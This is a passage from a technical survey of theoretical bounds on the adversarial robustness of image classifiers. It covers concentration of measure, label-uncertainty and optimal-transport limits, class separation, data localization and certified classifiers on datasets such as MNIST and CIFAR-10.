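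This refutes the inevitability claim, which was about every classifier, but it is weaker evidence about the classifiers people train, whose errors tend to be unusual or ambiguous pictures scattered among the ones they get right. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) therefore restricts the search to more plausible error sets, which lowers the limit on robustness. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) had already used labels, deriving a limit from the distance between two classes. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extended this approach to many classes.

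The claim that concentration is not an important factor also goes slightly beyond the measurements. Suppose the toy case above had another direction, in which the data had a standard deviation of only 0.1. A half-space cut across this direction and containing 5% of the data would expand to 99.96% under the same change of 0.5. The distribution as a whole would still barely concentrate, because an ideal classifier could put its errors in the wide direction. But a classifier whose errors depended on the narrow direction would be vulnerable almost everywhere. Photographs vary a great deal in a few directions and very little in most of the others. So geometry may help explain why the errors that remain after training are close to most images, even though it doesn't force them to be.

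### Rare errors and larger images

These methods are of little use for studying classifiers that almost never make a mistake, because the datasets are too small. Among 30,000 test images, a set of probability 0.01% contains about three, so any estimate of its expansion would depend mostly on chance.

All of the images are also small, at most 32 by 32 pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made this criticism in 2026, and added that nobody had measured how the concentration of the same pictures changes from low to high resolution. The closest thing to an estimate for ImageNet is still the one Zhang and colleagues made in 2020 from generated photographs of the same small size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the volume that each class occupies for larger images, up to 96 by 96 pixels, but volume doesn't determine concentration. A sphere, for example, has zero volume in the space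 around it, yet it concentrates strongly.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of h for full-size photographs, though calculations with half-spaces suggest what it would be. The single-pixel calculation for ℓ∞ changes doesn't depend on n, so if a pixel value still has a standard deviation of about 0.25 at 224 by 224 pixels, some set with probability 5% again expands to only 6.4% under a change of 8 grey levels.

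For ℓ2 changes of a fixed size, larger images might be less concentrated than smaller ones. If overall brightness still varies by 0.1 per value, the standard deviation in that direction rises from 5.5 at n = 3,072 to 38.8 at n = 150,528. A change of length 3 then expands a half-space containing 5% of the distribution to 13.5% for the small images, but only to 5.8% for the large ones. On a sphere of fixed radius, the expansion would grow with n instead. Photographs differ because their pixels can all get brighter together, and this variation does not average out as the number of pixels increases.

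## 2019 to 2023: limits that take class labels into account

The concentration estimates depend only on where images lie. If someone reassigned all the labels in CIFAR-10 at random, h(α, ε) would stay the same, even though nobody could learn to predict the new labels. Researchers then took labels into account in two ways. Some required a classifier's errors to include images that people find hard to label. Others did not use concentration and instead checked whether images of different classes are close enough for an attacker to make them indistinguishable.

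### Errors in unlikely places

*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, by Xiao Zhang and David Evans, illustrates the problem with two Gaussian classes, where each point's correct label is that of the nearer centre. Zhang and Evans proved that the error set that expands least is a half-space at the far end of one class. Points there have the same label as their neighbours, so even a very simple classifier would label them correctly. Real classifiers are more likely to make mistakes near the border between the classes.

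Suppose the centres are four standard deviations apart and a classifier is wrong on 5% of points. The share of points within one standard deviation of an error is 19% if the errors lie at the far end of one class and 28% if they fill a strip along the border.

To find out which photographs are hard to label, Zhang and Evans used CIFAR-10H, for which several people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Let p be the share of people who chose an image's official label, and q the share who chose the most popular other label. Then

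label uncertainty = 1 − p + q.

The score is 0 if everyone chose the official label. It is 0.5 if 70% of people chose the official label, "cat", and 20% chose "dog". It is 1 if the official label tied with another for the most votes, and 2 if everyone agreed on a different label. The label uncertainty of a set is the average score of its images.

More than 80% of the images score below 0.1, and about 2% score above 0.7. (The paper also mentions some 400 images above 1.2, which can't be right, because 2% of the test set is only 200 images.)

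Classifiers make more mistakes on uncertain images. Among the leading models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, the misclassified images had an average score between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set. But an average of 0.23 means at most 23% of the mistakes can be on images that score 1 or more. For the other misclassified images, people still chose the official label more often than any other.

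### How much the label condition lowers the limit

Zhang and Evans then repeated the search for the set that expands least, but required its label uncertainty to be at least γ = 0.17. They used half of the test images for the search and the other half to measure the result. Their algorithm adds one ball at a time, like the 2019 search for ℓ2 changes, but discards any ball whose images have an average label uncertainty below γ. For ℓ∞ changes, it does the same with cubes.

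The table gives the estimated limits on robustness for classifiers with about 5% errors.

| Size of change | Without labels | With label uncertainty of at least 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 grey levels (ℓ∞) | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| 8 grey levels (ℓ∞) | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| 16 grey levels (ℓ∞) | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| 0.5 (ℓ2) | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| 1.0 (ℓ2) | 92.2% | 87.8% |
| 1.5 (ℓ2) | 91.8% | 82.9% |

For changes of 8 grey levels, the condition makes little difference at this error rate, but at an error rate of 8% it lowers the limit from 90% to 82%. The best model at the time had about that error rate and a robust accuracy of 66%, so the condition would account for 8 of the 24 percentage points between that accuracy and the old limit.

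A better set probably exists, and as with the earlier estimates, it would raise the limit above the 82% that Zhang and Evans describe as about the most robustness one can hope for. One candidate combines the 2% of images that score above 0.7 with a half-space containing another 6%. Its average score is at least 0.175, so it meets the condition. When the set is expanded, the half-space grows only to about 7.5%, and the uncertain part gains few images if a change of 8 grey levels hardly affects how uncertain people are about a picture. The whole set then expands to roughly 10%, which puts the limit back at about 90%. The algorithm couldn't have found this set, because it requires every cube to meet the condition separately. Cubes had also done much worse than half-spaces in the earlier estimates.

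Averaging over the error set is therefore a weak way to rule out implausible classifiers. A stricter condition might lower the limit further, but defining one would require knowing more about which errors classifiers make.

Another experiment by Zhang and Evans suggests that ambiguous images cause few of the failures. They let a robust classifier decline to answer on the 2% of images with scores above 0.7. Its accuracy under attack rose from 59.5% to 60.4%, so these images accounted for only about 1.7 of the 40.5 percentage points of failures. The method needs several human labels per image, which few datasets have. Zhang and Evans tried to estimate uncertainty from a network's own confidence instead, but the estimates matched people's uncertainty poorly.

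### Pairs of images that conflict

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal used labels more directly in 2019. If a picture of a cat and a picture of a horse are at most 2ε apart, the image halfway between them is within ε of both, so an attacker can turn either picture into it. A classifier has to give this halfway image a single label, so it must fail on at least one of the two pictures. We will call such a pair a conflict.

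Suppose there are 100 images from each of two classes, and at most 6 conflicting pairs can be chosen with no image in common. A classifier makes at least one error on each pair, so it makes at least 6 errors in 200, or 3%. The pairs must not overlap because one unusual image might conflict with many others, and a classifier could resolve all of those conflicts by misclassifying only that image.

The bound is exact. If at most 6 conflicting pairs can be chosen so that no two share an image, then by a theorem of König and Egerváry, there are 6 images such that every conflicting pair includes at least one of them. A classifier that gets those 6 wrong can still give every point within ε of any of the other 194 images that image's label, because no two of those 194 conflict.

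For continuous distributions, the counterpart of matching pairs is optimal transport, the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. Here moving a point costs nothing if the distance is at most 2ε, and 1 otherwise. If C is the lowest average cost of moving one class onto the other, and the classes are equally likely, then

least possible error under attack = (1 − C)/2.

In the example, moving an image counts as 0 for 6 images and as 1 for the other 94, so C is 0.94 and the error is again 3%. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) uses the same idea to find the best robust classifiers for several one-dimensional distributions.

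The lowest possible error rate under attack is easy to calculate for two Gaussian classes of equal size, with standard deviation 1 and centres 4 apart. The correct label is now the class a point came from. The attacker moves every point by ε towards the other centre, which leaves the centres 4 − 2ε apart. No classifier can then have an error rate below Φ(−(2 − ε)), and a flat boundary midway between the centres achieves it. This minimum is 2.3% without an attack, 15.9% for ε = 1, and 50% for ε = 2.

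Unlike the concentration bounds, this bound doesn't require the classifier to make errors before the attack. It can be positive even when a perfect classifier exists, as long as the classes come close together. It can also be zero for a strongly concentrated distribution, such as the concentric spheres under changes below 0.15.

### No conflicts at the usual sizes of change

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal computed the bound for classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 2,000 training images per class. In CIFAR-10 these classes are cats and horses. The bound was zero for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.5 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and up to 0.2, or 51 grey levels, on CIFAR-10. At 0.5 an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so the error jumps to 50%.

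*Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) puts the thresholds for ℓ2 changes at around 3.0 for MNIST and 4.0 for CIFAR-10, using 5,000 images per class. Below these sizes, some classifier gets all of these images right under attack, but training did not find such a classifier in the 2019 experiments. Adversarial training on cats and horses stopped converging at an ℓ2 change of 1.5, even though the researchers tested the network on its training images.

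With more than two classes, counting conflicting pairs is not enough. Suppose that three images from three classes are all the same distance s apart. Each pair conflicts if s is at most 2ε, but a single point lies within ε of all three only if s is at most 1.73ε. If s is between these values, an attacker can make any two of the images indistinguishable, but not all three. A classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels is then right half of the time. If s is at most 1.73ε, the attacker can make all three indistinguishable, and no classifier can be right more than a third of the time on average.

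Dai and colleagues turned this into a linear program in 2023. Each image has an unknown q, the probability that the classifier labels it correctly under the worst attack. If an attack can move images from different classes to the same point, their values of q add up to at most 1, because the classifier's probabilities for those classes at that point add up to at most 1. The least possible error is 1 minus the largest average q that satisfies all these constraints.

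In practice, the groups of three or more hardly affected the bound. The CIFAR-10 training set has 3 million conflicting triples and 10 million quadruples at an ℓ2 change of 3, but adding them to the program left the bound unchanged. Leaving them out also saves time, since at a change of 4 the calculation took about three minutes with pairs only, three hours with triples, and more than a day with quadruples.

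Dai and colleagues compared the bound with the best provably robust classifiers they could find. On MNIST, these had an error of 27% for changes of size 1.52 and 44% for changes of size 2. On CIFAR-10, the error was 60% for changes of size 1 and 80% for changes of size 2. The researchers give the least possible error as zero in all four cases, although their own figures for the digits 1, 4 and 7 show 0.45% for MNIST at size 2, which is still far below 44%. When they trained on only three CIFAR-10 classes (planes, birds and ships), the error on the training images did not fall much below 60%, compared with 67% for guessing, at a size of change where the bound was near zero. Larger networks helped only with the smallest changes tested.

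### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, used ℓ∞ distance to look for the closest pair of images with different labels in four whole datasets. They compared training images with each other, and test images with training images. If the closest pair is 2r apart, changing each image by less than r cannot make any of the compared pairs with different labels identical.

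| Dataset | Usual ε | Closest pair, training images | Closest pair, test and training | No conflicts among training images below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.11 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

Restricted ImageNet contains a subset of the ImageNet classes. The training figures exclude a few bad examples. In SVHN, for instance, the researchers removed three of 73,257 images because one picture appeared twice with different labels and another was mostly noise. Even the larger ε of 0.3 that many researchers use for MNIST is below the threshold.

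Yang and colleagues then proved that this separation is enough for a perfect robust classifier to exist. The classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. An image from class y is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other class. After a change smaller than r, the image is less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so its label stays the same.

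"Class" here means every possible image in the class. A nearest-neighbour rule that uses only training images is a different classifier, because a new picture of a cat may be closer to a training image of a horse than to any training image of a cat. The separation in the table does not measure distances within a class.

### Why a sample can look better separated than it is

These measurements can be misleading because they use a finite set of images, and random points in high dimensions are far apart even when their distributions overlap. For the two Gaussian classes with centres 4 apart, a point from one class is typically about 78 from a point of the other in 3,072 dimensions. Even the closest pair among 5,000 points of each class would be about 73 apart. The matching bound for that sample is therefore zero for changes up to about 36, although no classifier can do better than guessing once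 the change reaches 2.

Bhagoji and colleagues raised this objection to their own method in 2021. They compared sample bounds with the exact answer for Gaussian data and found that the gap grew with the dimension. On real images, the bound rose as they added more images. Dai and colleagues' results for the digits 1, 4 and 7 show the same trend. At an ℓ2 change of 2, the lowest possible error was 0.20% with 1,000 images per digit and 0.45% with the full training set, which is about six times as large. At a change of 3, the corresponding figures were 8.8% and 11.0%.

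A classifier can fit chance patterns in a sample, so the bound computed from the sample is on average no higher than the true one. A clearly positive bound is therefore good evidence of a real limit, but a bound of zero may only mean that the sample is too small.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't establish separation for the whole distribution. They argue that any close pairs must be rare, since none turned up between the test and training sets. That is a reasonable inference about how a classifier could perform on those test sets. It doesn't extend to the whole distribution, because a fresh test set from the two overlapping Gaussians would look just as well separated.

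Photographs are much less spread out than a Gaussian cloud with equal variance in every direction, so the distortion is probably far smaller for them, though nobody has shown how much smaller. Human labeling gives better evidence for separation, because the true bound applies to people too. If people still label nearly all attacked images correctly, few real conflicts can exist at that size of change.

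Even if the classes are truly separated, it may not be possible to learn the robust classifier from data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any size of training set, there is a family of two-class problems that each have a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, but on which every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51%, barely better than guessing. Without an attack, the problems are easy. The label is the sign of one coordinate, so a simple algorithm always learns a linear classifier that is perfectly accurate. The problems are artificial, and photographs may not be like them, but the theorem means that a bound of zero can't show that better training would close the gap.

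## 2023 onwards: data confined to small volumes can be classified robustly

People still recognise photographs after small changes, so photographs must violate an assumption of at least one theorem from 2018. In 2023, Pal and colleagues (whose two classes on a sphere were the earlier example where the sphere theorem is vacuous) asked what must be true of the data if a robust classifier exists, and which property of the data would guarantee one. Both answers involve volume.

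### Two meanings of "concentrated"

In their 2023 paper, a distribution is "concentrated" if nearly all of its probability lies in a set of exponentially small volume. To distinguish this from concentration of measure, a related but different property, Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, renamed it localization. A class is localized at rate r if some set S holds at least 1 − δ of its probability and

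Vol(S) ≤ C·exp(−rn),

where δ is small and C is a constant.

A distribution can be both localized and concentrated. Suppose n values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and a. The distribution fills a volume of aⁿ, so it is localized at rate ln(1/a), which increases as a gets smaller. But if distance is the number of changed values, a has no effect on how strongly the distribution concentrates. At most 2·exp(−t²/n) of the probability is t or more changes away from any set that holds half of it.

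### What robustness implies about volume

Pal and colleagues place all inputs in the ball of radius 1 in n dimensions and use the corrupted-instance definition with ℓ2 changes of up to ε. Suppose a classifier withstands these changes on all but a share δ of the inputs. Then for some class k, it withstands them on at least a share 1 − δ of that class's inputs. Let A be the region it labels k, and let A₋ be the part of A at least ε from A's boundary. An input of class k outside A₋ is either misclassified or within ε of a point the classifier labels differently, so A₋ contains at least a share 1 − δ of class k.

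The Brunn–Minkowski inequality limits the volume of A₋. For two sets E and F, let E + F be the set of all sums of a point in E and a point in F. Then

Vol(E + F)^(1/n) ≥ Vol(E)^(1/n) + Vol(F)^(1/n).

Take E = A₋, and let F be the ball of radius ε around the origin. Their sum lies inside A. The volume of F is εⁿ times that of the unit ball, which is at least as large as A. This gives

Vol(A)^(1/n) ≥ Vol(A₋)^(1/n) + ε·Vol(A)^(1/n),

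and therefore

Vol(A₋) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ·Vol(A) ≤ exp(−εn)·Vol(A).

For ε = 0.01 and n = 3,072, nearly all of the class lies in at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the ball.

This condition is weaker than it sounds, because even a ball of radius 0.99 has only 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the volume of the unit ball. A class could be spread evenly over that whole ball and still meet the condition. The theorem's assumptions already guarantee about as much. Pal and colleagues assume that no input lies within 0.1 of the unit ball's surface and that ε is at most 0.1. Every class then fits in a ball of radius 0.9, which has less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of the volume, whether or not a robust classifier exists. Beyond this, the proof shows that the robust part of a class must be tiny compared with A, the region that carries its label.

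Localization alone is therefore not enough for a robust classifier to exist. For example, two classes could each evenly fill one half of the ball of radius 0.9. Both classes are then extremely localized, but in 3,072 dimensions 99.8% of the points are within 0.05 of the boundary between the halves. Each of these points is at most 0.1 from its mirror image in the other class. The two points form a conflicting pair for changes of 0.05, so no classifier can be right on much more than half of the points under attack.

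### Separation makes a robust classifier possible

For this reason Pal and colleagues also define a stronger condition, now called strong localization. It requires each class k to have a set S_k that contains at least a share 1 − δ of the class, and at most a share γ of class k may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. If both requirements hold, some classifier has an adversarial risk of at most δ + γ.

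The construction expands every S_k by ε and removes any part that also lies in another class's expanded set. The classifier assigns the label k to what remains and an arbitrary label everywhere else. If an input of class k is in S_k and more than 2ε from every other set, then after a change of up to ε it is still within ε of S_k and more than ε from the others, so its label is still k. Inputs that don't meet both conditions make up at most δ + γ of the class.

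This proof relies on the separation between classes and doesn't use volume. When δ = γ = 0, the result is essentially the theorem of Yang and colleagues for separated classes. The main advance is that a few inputs may violate the separation. The 2024 paper extends the proof from ℓ2 changes to any measure of distance.

An example from the 2023 paper shows that classes can be classified robustly even if their volume doesn't shrink exponentially with dimension. Inputs lie in the cube whose coordinates run from −1 to 1. The first coordinate is almost zero in class 1, the second is almost zero in class 2, and the remaining coordinates in each class are spread evenly. If "almost zero" means within 0.0034 of zero, each class fills about 0.3% of the cube in any number of dimensions. The paper's construction gives a classifier for this data with an adversarial risk of at most 10.3% for ℓ2 changes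 of 0.05.

The distance 2ε cannot be replaced with ε in general, although Pal and colleagues suspect that a better construction could allow it. If each class consists of a single point and the two points are 1.5ε apart, neither is within ε of the other, but they still form a conflicting pair.

Pal and colleagues argue that photographs are probably strongly localized, because a small change to a picture that is clearly of a dog hardly ever produces a picture of a cat. The sets they are localized on could still be too complicated for any practical method to find. The theorem shows only that a robust classifier exists, and *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* proved that such a classifier can exist without being learnable from a realistic amount of data.

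### A classifier for data near flat subspaces

Pal and colleagues built a classifier for the special case where each class lies close to its own low-dimensional linear subspace (a flat sheet through the origin). Photographs of one face under different lighting are a standard example. The classifier tries to write a new input as a combination of a few training images plus a small remainder, then labels the input based on the classes of those images.

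The guarantee comes from an equivalent geometric problem. Let K be the set of all vectors d whose inner product with every training image lies between −1 and 1. K is a polytope, a solid with flat faces. The classifier multiplies the input x by a fixed number w and finds the point of K nearest to wx. If that point lies on the surface of K, its inner product with some of the training images is exactly 1 or −1. These images are called active, and the classifier outputs their majority label. All inputs whose nearest points lie on the same face have the same active images, and so get the same label.

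A two-dimensional example shows the shape of the guaranteed region. Let the training images be (1, 0) with label A and (0, 1) with label B, and w = 2. K is the square with coordinates between −1 and 1. The input (0.9, 0.1) becomes (1.8, 0.2), whose nearest point in the square is (1, 0.2). Only the first training image is active, so the label is A. The same holds for every input whose first coordinate is at least 0.5 and whose second is strictly between −0.5 and 0.5. An attacker could move the input to (100, 0.1) without changing its label, but raising the second coordinate from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the other training image active too.

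So the guarantee covers an unbounded polyhedron instead of a ball, allowing very large changes in some directions and perhaps only tiny ones in others.

In the main experiment, the researchers scaled MNIST images to length 1 and used 10,000 of them as training images. The subspace classifier was about 97% accurate. For comparison, the provable accuracy of randomized smoothing fell below 10%, the level of guessing, at changes of about 0.06. The researchers then attacked the smoothed classifier with changes confined to the polyhedron around each image. These attacks reduced its accuracy to below 10% at a size of about 0.4, while the subspace classifier's labels did not change.

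This shows that the polyhedra contain changes that fool smoothing. It doesn't show that the subspace classifier is more robust overall, because the attack was confined to the region where that classifier cannot change its answer. When the researchers attacked it without restriction, they found changes that fooled it. The comparison also put smoothing at a disadvantage by using only 100 noisy copies per image to compute its guarantee. Even if all 100 copies get the same label, the guarantee can't exceed 1.5 times the noise level, compared with 3.8 times for the 100,000 copies mentioned earlier.

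For CIFAR-10, Pal and colleagues applied the method to features computed by another network, because colour photographs don't lie near a few flat subspaces of pixel space. The guarantee covers changes to the features. Pal and colleagues leave open whether a small change to the pixels could cause a large change in the features.

### Attacks on a few pixels, and a Gaussian version

The 2024 paper covers attackers who may change a few values by any amount. Using Talagrand's inequality for the number of changed coordinates, Pal and colleagues proved that if a classifier withstands ε such changes on all but a share δ of the inputs, some class has at least 1 − δ of its probability in a volume of at most

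exp(−ε²/n)/(1 − Vol(A)),

where A is again the region with that class's label. They infer that ImageNet must be localized, because people aren't confused by a few altered pixels. But the class's robust part lies inside A anyway, so the bound adds information only if it is smaller than Vol(A). This requires ε to be greater than √(n·ln 4), which is 457 values for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. People can probably tolerate that many scattered changes, but robustness to "a few pixels" isn't enough for the inference.

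The classifier in this paper, Box-NN, stores a collection of labelled boxes, each giving a permitted range for every pixel. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their permitted ranges, and the image gets the label of the nearest box. Changing one pixel alters each distance by at most 1. If the nearest box is at distance 20 and the nearest box with a different label is at distance 50, changing fewer than 15 pixels cannot change the label.

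Box-NN guaranteed the right answer on at least half of the MNIST test images when up to 13 pixels are changed, compared with 12 for the best earlier method. On Fashion-MNIST the figures were 22 and 16. The earlier methods, which classify many versions of an image with different pixels hidden and take a vote, had higher provable accuracy than Box-NN against the smallest attacks. Pal and colleagues found it hard to fit good boxes to more complicated images, so the approach remains limited to simple datasets.

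Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) object that nobody knows how to find the localization sets for real data or estimate their parameters. Their paper, *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, shares an author with the earlier two and avoids the difficulty by passing each image through a pretrained encoder and treating each class of encoded images as a Gaussian. The sets are then ellipsoids, whose volume and overlap can be calculated from the mean and spread of each class. Their classifier picks the class whose Gaussian best accounts for the encoded image, after allowing for how common each class is. They limit how far a small pixel change can move the encoded image, which turns a guarantee for the encoded image into one for the original. They prove that the provable accuracy falls only gradually if the encoded classes are not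 quite Gaussian, and they report provable accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that matches or beats earlier methods.

### How small the classes of real images are

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localization on three datasets. VegSeed contains photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 contains photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB contains images from ten AI generators, and the task is to identify which generator made each one. The researchers reduced each picture to 32, 48, 64 and 96 pixels a side, so that the number of dimensions changed while the content stayed the same.

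They enclosed the images of each class in a box aligned with the principal components, with each side reaching from the lowest value to the highest. The decay rate is

λ = −ln(volume of the box)/n.

A box with equal sides and the same volume would have sides of length exp(−λ). The table gives the average λ over the classes of each dataset and the λ of each dataset as a whole.

| Images | 32 pixels | 48 pixels | 64 pixels | 96 pixels |
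|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average class | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| VegSeed, whole dataset | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
| Food-30, average class | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Food-30, whole dataset | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB, average class | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| ResynthDB, whole dataset | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

At 32 pixels, a typical VegSeed class fits in a box with a volume of about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷. The volume would shrink exponentially as n grows even if λ were constant, and here λ also rises with resolution.

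More than half of the localization in every row pair is common to the whole dataset. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike in any photograph, which confines all the classes to the same small part of the cube without separating them from each other.

### The cube theorem is vacuous for these images

If a class lies inside a box, its density ceiling U_c is at least the reciprocal of the box's volume, exp(λn). Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues put this into the corrected cube theorem. By the earlier formula for exponential growth, the resulting bound is vacuous unless the mean squared change per value, γ, exceeds about λ/π. For the average VegSeed class, this threshold is 0.25 at 32 pixels and 0.93 at 96 pixels. By comparison, γ is 1 between an all-black image and an all-white one, and typically only 0.17 between two random points of the cube. Successful attacks in the same study typically needed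 a γ between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. With λ = 0.80, n = 3,072 and γ = 10⁻⁴, the theorem's lower bound on the probability is −10¹⁰⁶⁶.

This conclusion holds even if the measurement is far off. A box usually contains a lot of empty space, so the true volume of a class is probably smaller and the true U_c even higher. The box could also be too small to contain the whole class, but even if it held only one part in 10¹⁰⁰ of the probability, U_c would still be at least 10⁹⁶⁷ and the bound would remain vacuous.

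### What the measurement leaves open

The values of λ are less certain. The method needs more images than dimensions, because otherwise the box is flat in some directions and has zero volume. At 96 × 96 pixels, the dimension n is 27,648, but a VegSeed class has only 300 photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. They describe this as a numerical device and don't claim that the altered copies represent the true class.

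A new photograph could easily fall outside such a box. In any fixed direction, a newly drawn photograph has a 2 in 301 chance of lying beyond the range of 300 earlier ones. Over 3,072 directions, it would be expected to fall outside the range in about 20, though the altered copies widen the box and should reduce this number. The box is therefore weak evidence for localization, which requires *almost all* of a class to lie in a tiny volume.

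Part of the rise in λ may also come from the method. When the number of images is barely larger than the number of dimensions, the sample's spread in some directions is much smaller than the distribution's. For 30,000 independent images from any Gaussian distribution, this effect would add about 0.03 to λ at 32 pixels and about 0.39 at 96 pixels. The effect could be larger for altered copies of a few hundred originals, but it probably doesn't explain the whole rise, which is more than 2 for VegSeed.

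The study also did not test whether the classes are separated, the condition that guarantees a robust classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider such a test generally intractable for real image distributions. Yang and colleagues found well-separated images in other datasets, but their measurements have the weakness of any finite sample. ResynthDB may be a hard case because all ten generators used the same prompts.

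In their conference slides, Pal and colleagues describe the impossibility results as "vacuous for natural data-distributions". That is justified for theorems that depend on a density ceiling, but not for those that rely on concentration within each class, because a class can occupy a tiny volume and still be concentrated. Suppose the 3,072 values of an image vary independently around a fixed picture, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A box around 30,000 such images would give a λ of about 0.9, higher than the VegSeed average at that resolution. But if a classifier gets 1% of them wrong, 99% lie within 0.23 of an error, and γ is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, well within the range of real attacks.

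Real classes vary much more in some directions than in others, so a classifier's vulnerability depends on which directions it relies on. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* reports that image data contain low-magnitude directions that help ordinary classifiers generalize but not robust ones. Directions in which a class hardly varies also make its box small. At 96 pixels, the equal-sided version of the average VegSeed box has sides of 0.054. An ℓ2 change of that length, with γ of about 10⁻⁷, would move an image across the full width of the class in such a direction.

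## Does higher image resolution make classifiers easier to fool?

If concentration makes classifiers fragile, larger images should be easier to fool. For classes spread evenly over the pixel cube, at least 99% of inputs are vulnerable to an ℓ2 change of ε = 0.95 at any resolution. Going from 64 to 400 pixels a side raises the number of pixel values, n, from 12,288 to 480,000, so the mean square change per value, γ = ε²/n, falls 39-fold.

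Higher resolution doesn't make the classifier in this example easier to fool if the change to the image is measured by ℓ2 length. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, argue for comparing the change per value instead. Resizing an image leaves the mean square of its pixel values about the same, so a fixed γ keeps the change equally strong relative to the image. They accept that this is only a rough guide to what people notice, since the eye is more sensitive to some patterns than to others.

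### Digits enlarged by copying pixels

Shafahi and colleagues increased the dimension of MNIST images without changing anything else by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. With b = 2, the image grows from 28 to 56 pixels a side, and its dimension n rises from 784 to 3,136.

"Are adversarial examples inevitable?" proves that enlarging images of digits by a factor of b in width and height raises the limit on robustness by exactly b. If, for every classifier of the original digits, at least a share p of some class has an adversarial example within ε, then for every classifier of the enlarged digits, at least a share p of that class has one within bε. The converse also holds.

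The first half of the proof starts with any classifier F of enlarged digits. Enlarging a small digit and passing it to F gives a classifier of small digits, so by assumption a change of length ε fools this combined classifier on a share p of the class. Enlarging copies each changed value b² times, which multiplies the length of the change by b, so a change of length bε fools F on the same share of enlarged digits.

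For the converse, suppose every classifier of enlarged digits can be fooled by a change of length bε, and let f be any classifier of small digits. Averaging each block of an enlarged digit and passing the result to f gives a classifier of enlarged digits, so some change of length bε fools it. Averaging divides the length of that change by at least b, because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. The averaged change therefore has length at most ε, and it fools f.

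Since n grows by a factor of b² and the length by a factor of b, γ stays the same. The cube theorem doesn't contradict this. Shafahi and colleagues describe U_c as growing just fast enough to cancel the effect of dimension. Strictly speaking, U_c is infinite, because the identical pixels confine the enlarged digits to a lower-dimensional subspace.

Although this limit rises with resolution, ordinary networks trained on enlarged digits were far easier to fool than the one trained on the originals. With adversarial training, the curve of vulnerability against the ℓ2 length of the perturbation doubled in width at 56 pixels and again at 112, as the theorem predicts for the limit. Shafahi and colleagues suspected that these networks were close to the limit. The doubling is weak evidence that they were, because any network that had learned to average each block of pixels would show it, however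 fragile it was on the original digits.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared datasets with different content but nearly the same dimension. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 dimensions and digits of 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136, and both datasets have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 networks were far more fragile, with or without adversarial training. This is the main evidence for their view that varied photographs are more vulnerable because they have a lower U_c. The half-space estimates of 2021 count against that explanation, because they showed hardly any concentration in CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ changes. Content evidently matters a great deal, but probably not because concentration lowers the limit on robustness.

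### How a network's weights can produce the effect

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues doubted that the data contributed to adversarial vulnerability. Neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises, so they expected larger images to help a classifier. They therefore looked for the cause in the network.

Researchers usually start training a neuron with n inputs from random weights of typical size 1/√n, which keeps its output at about the same scale for any n. An attacker who may change each input by up to 0.01 can increase the output by raising the inputs with positive weights and lowering the others. The n small effects add up to roughly 0.01 × n × 1/√n, or 0.01 × √n, which is about 0.55 for n = 3,072 and 3.9 for n = 150,528. With random changes of the same size, most of the effects cancel and the output moves by only about 0.01 in either case.

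Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that deep ReLU networks behave the same way before training, almost regardless of their architecture. The ℓ2 length of the gradient doesn't depend on n, so the change needed should have about the same ℓ2 length at every resolution. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a similar result for random-weight networks whose layers get narrower. For most such networks, most inputs have an adversarial example at a distance of about the input's length divided by √n, and following the gradient finds it. An image's length grows like √n, so this distance also stays constant as resolution increases.

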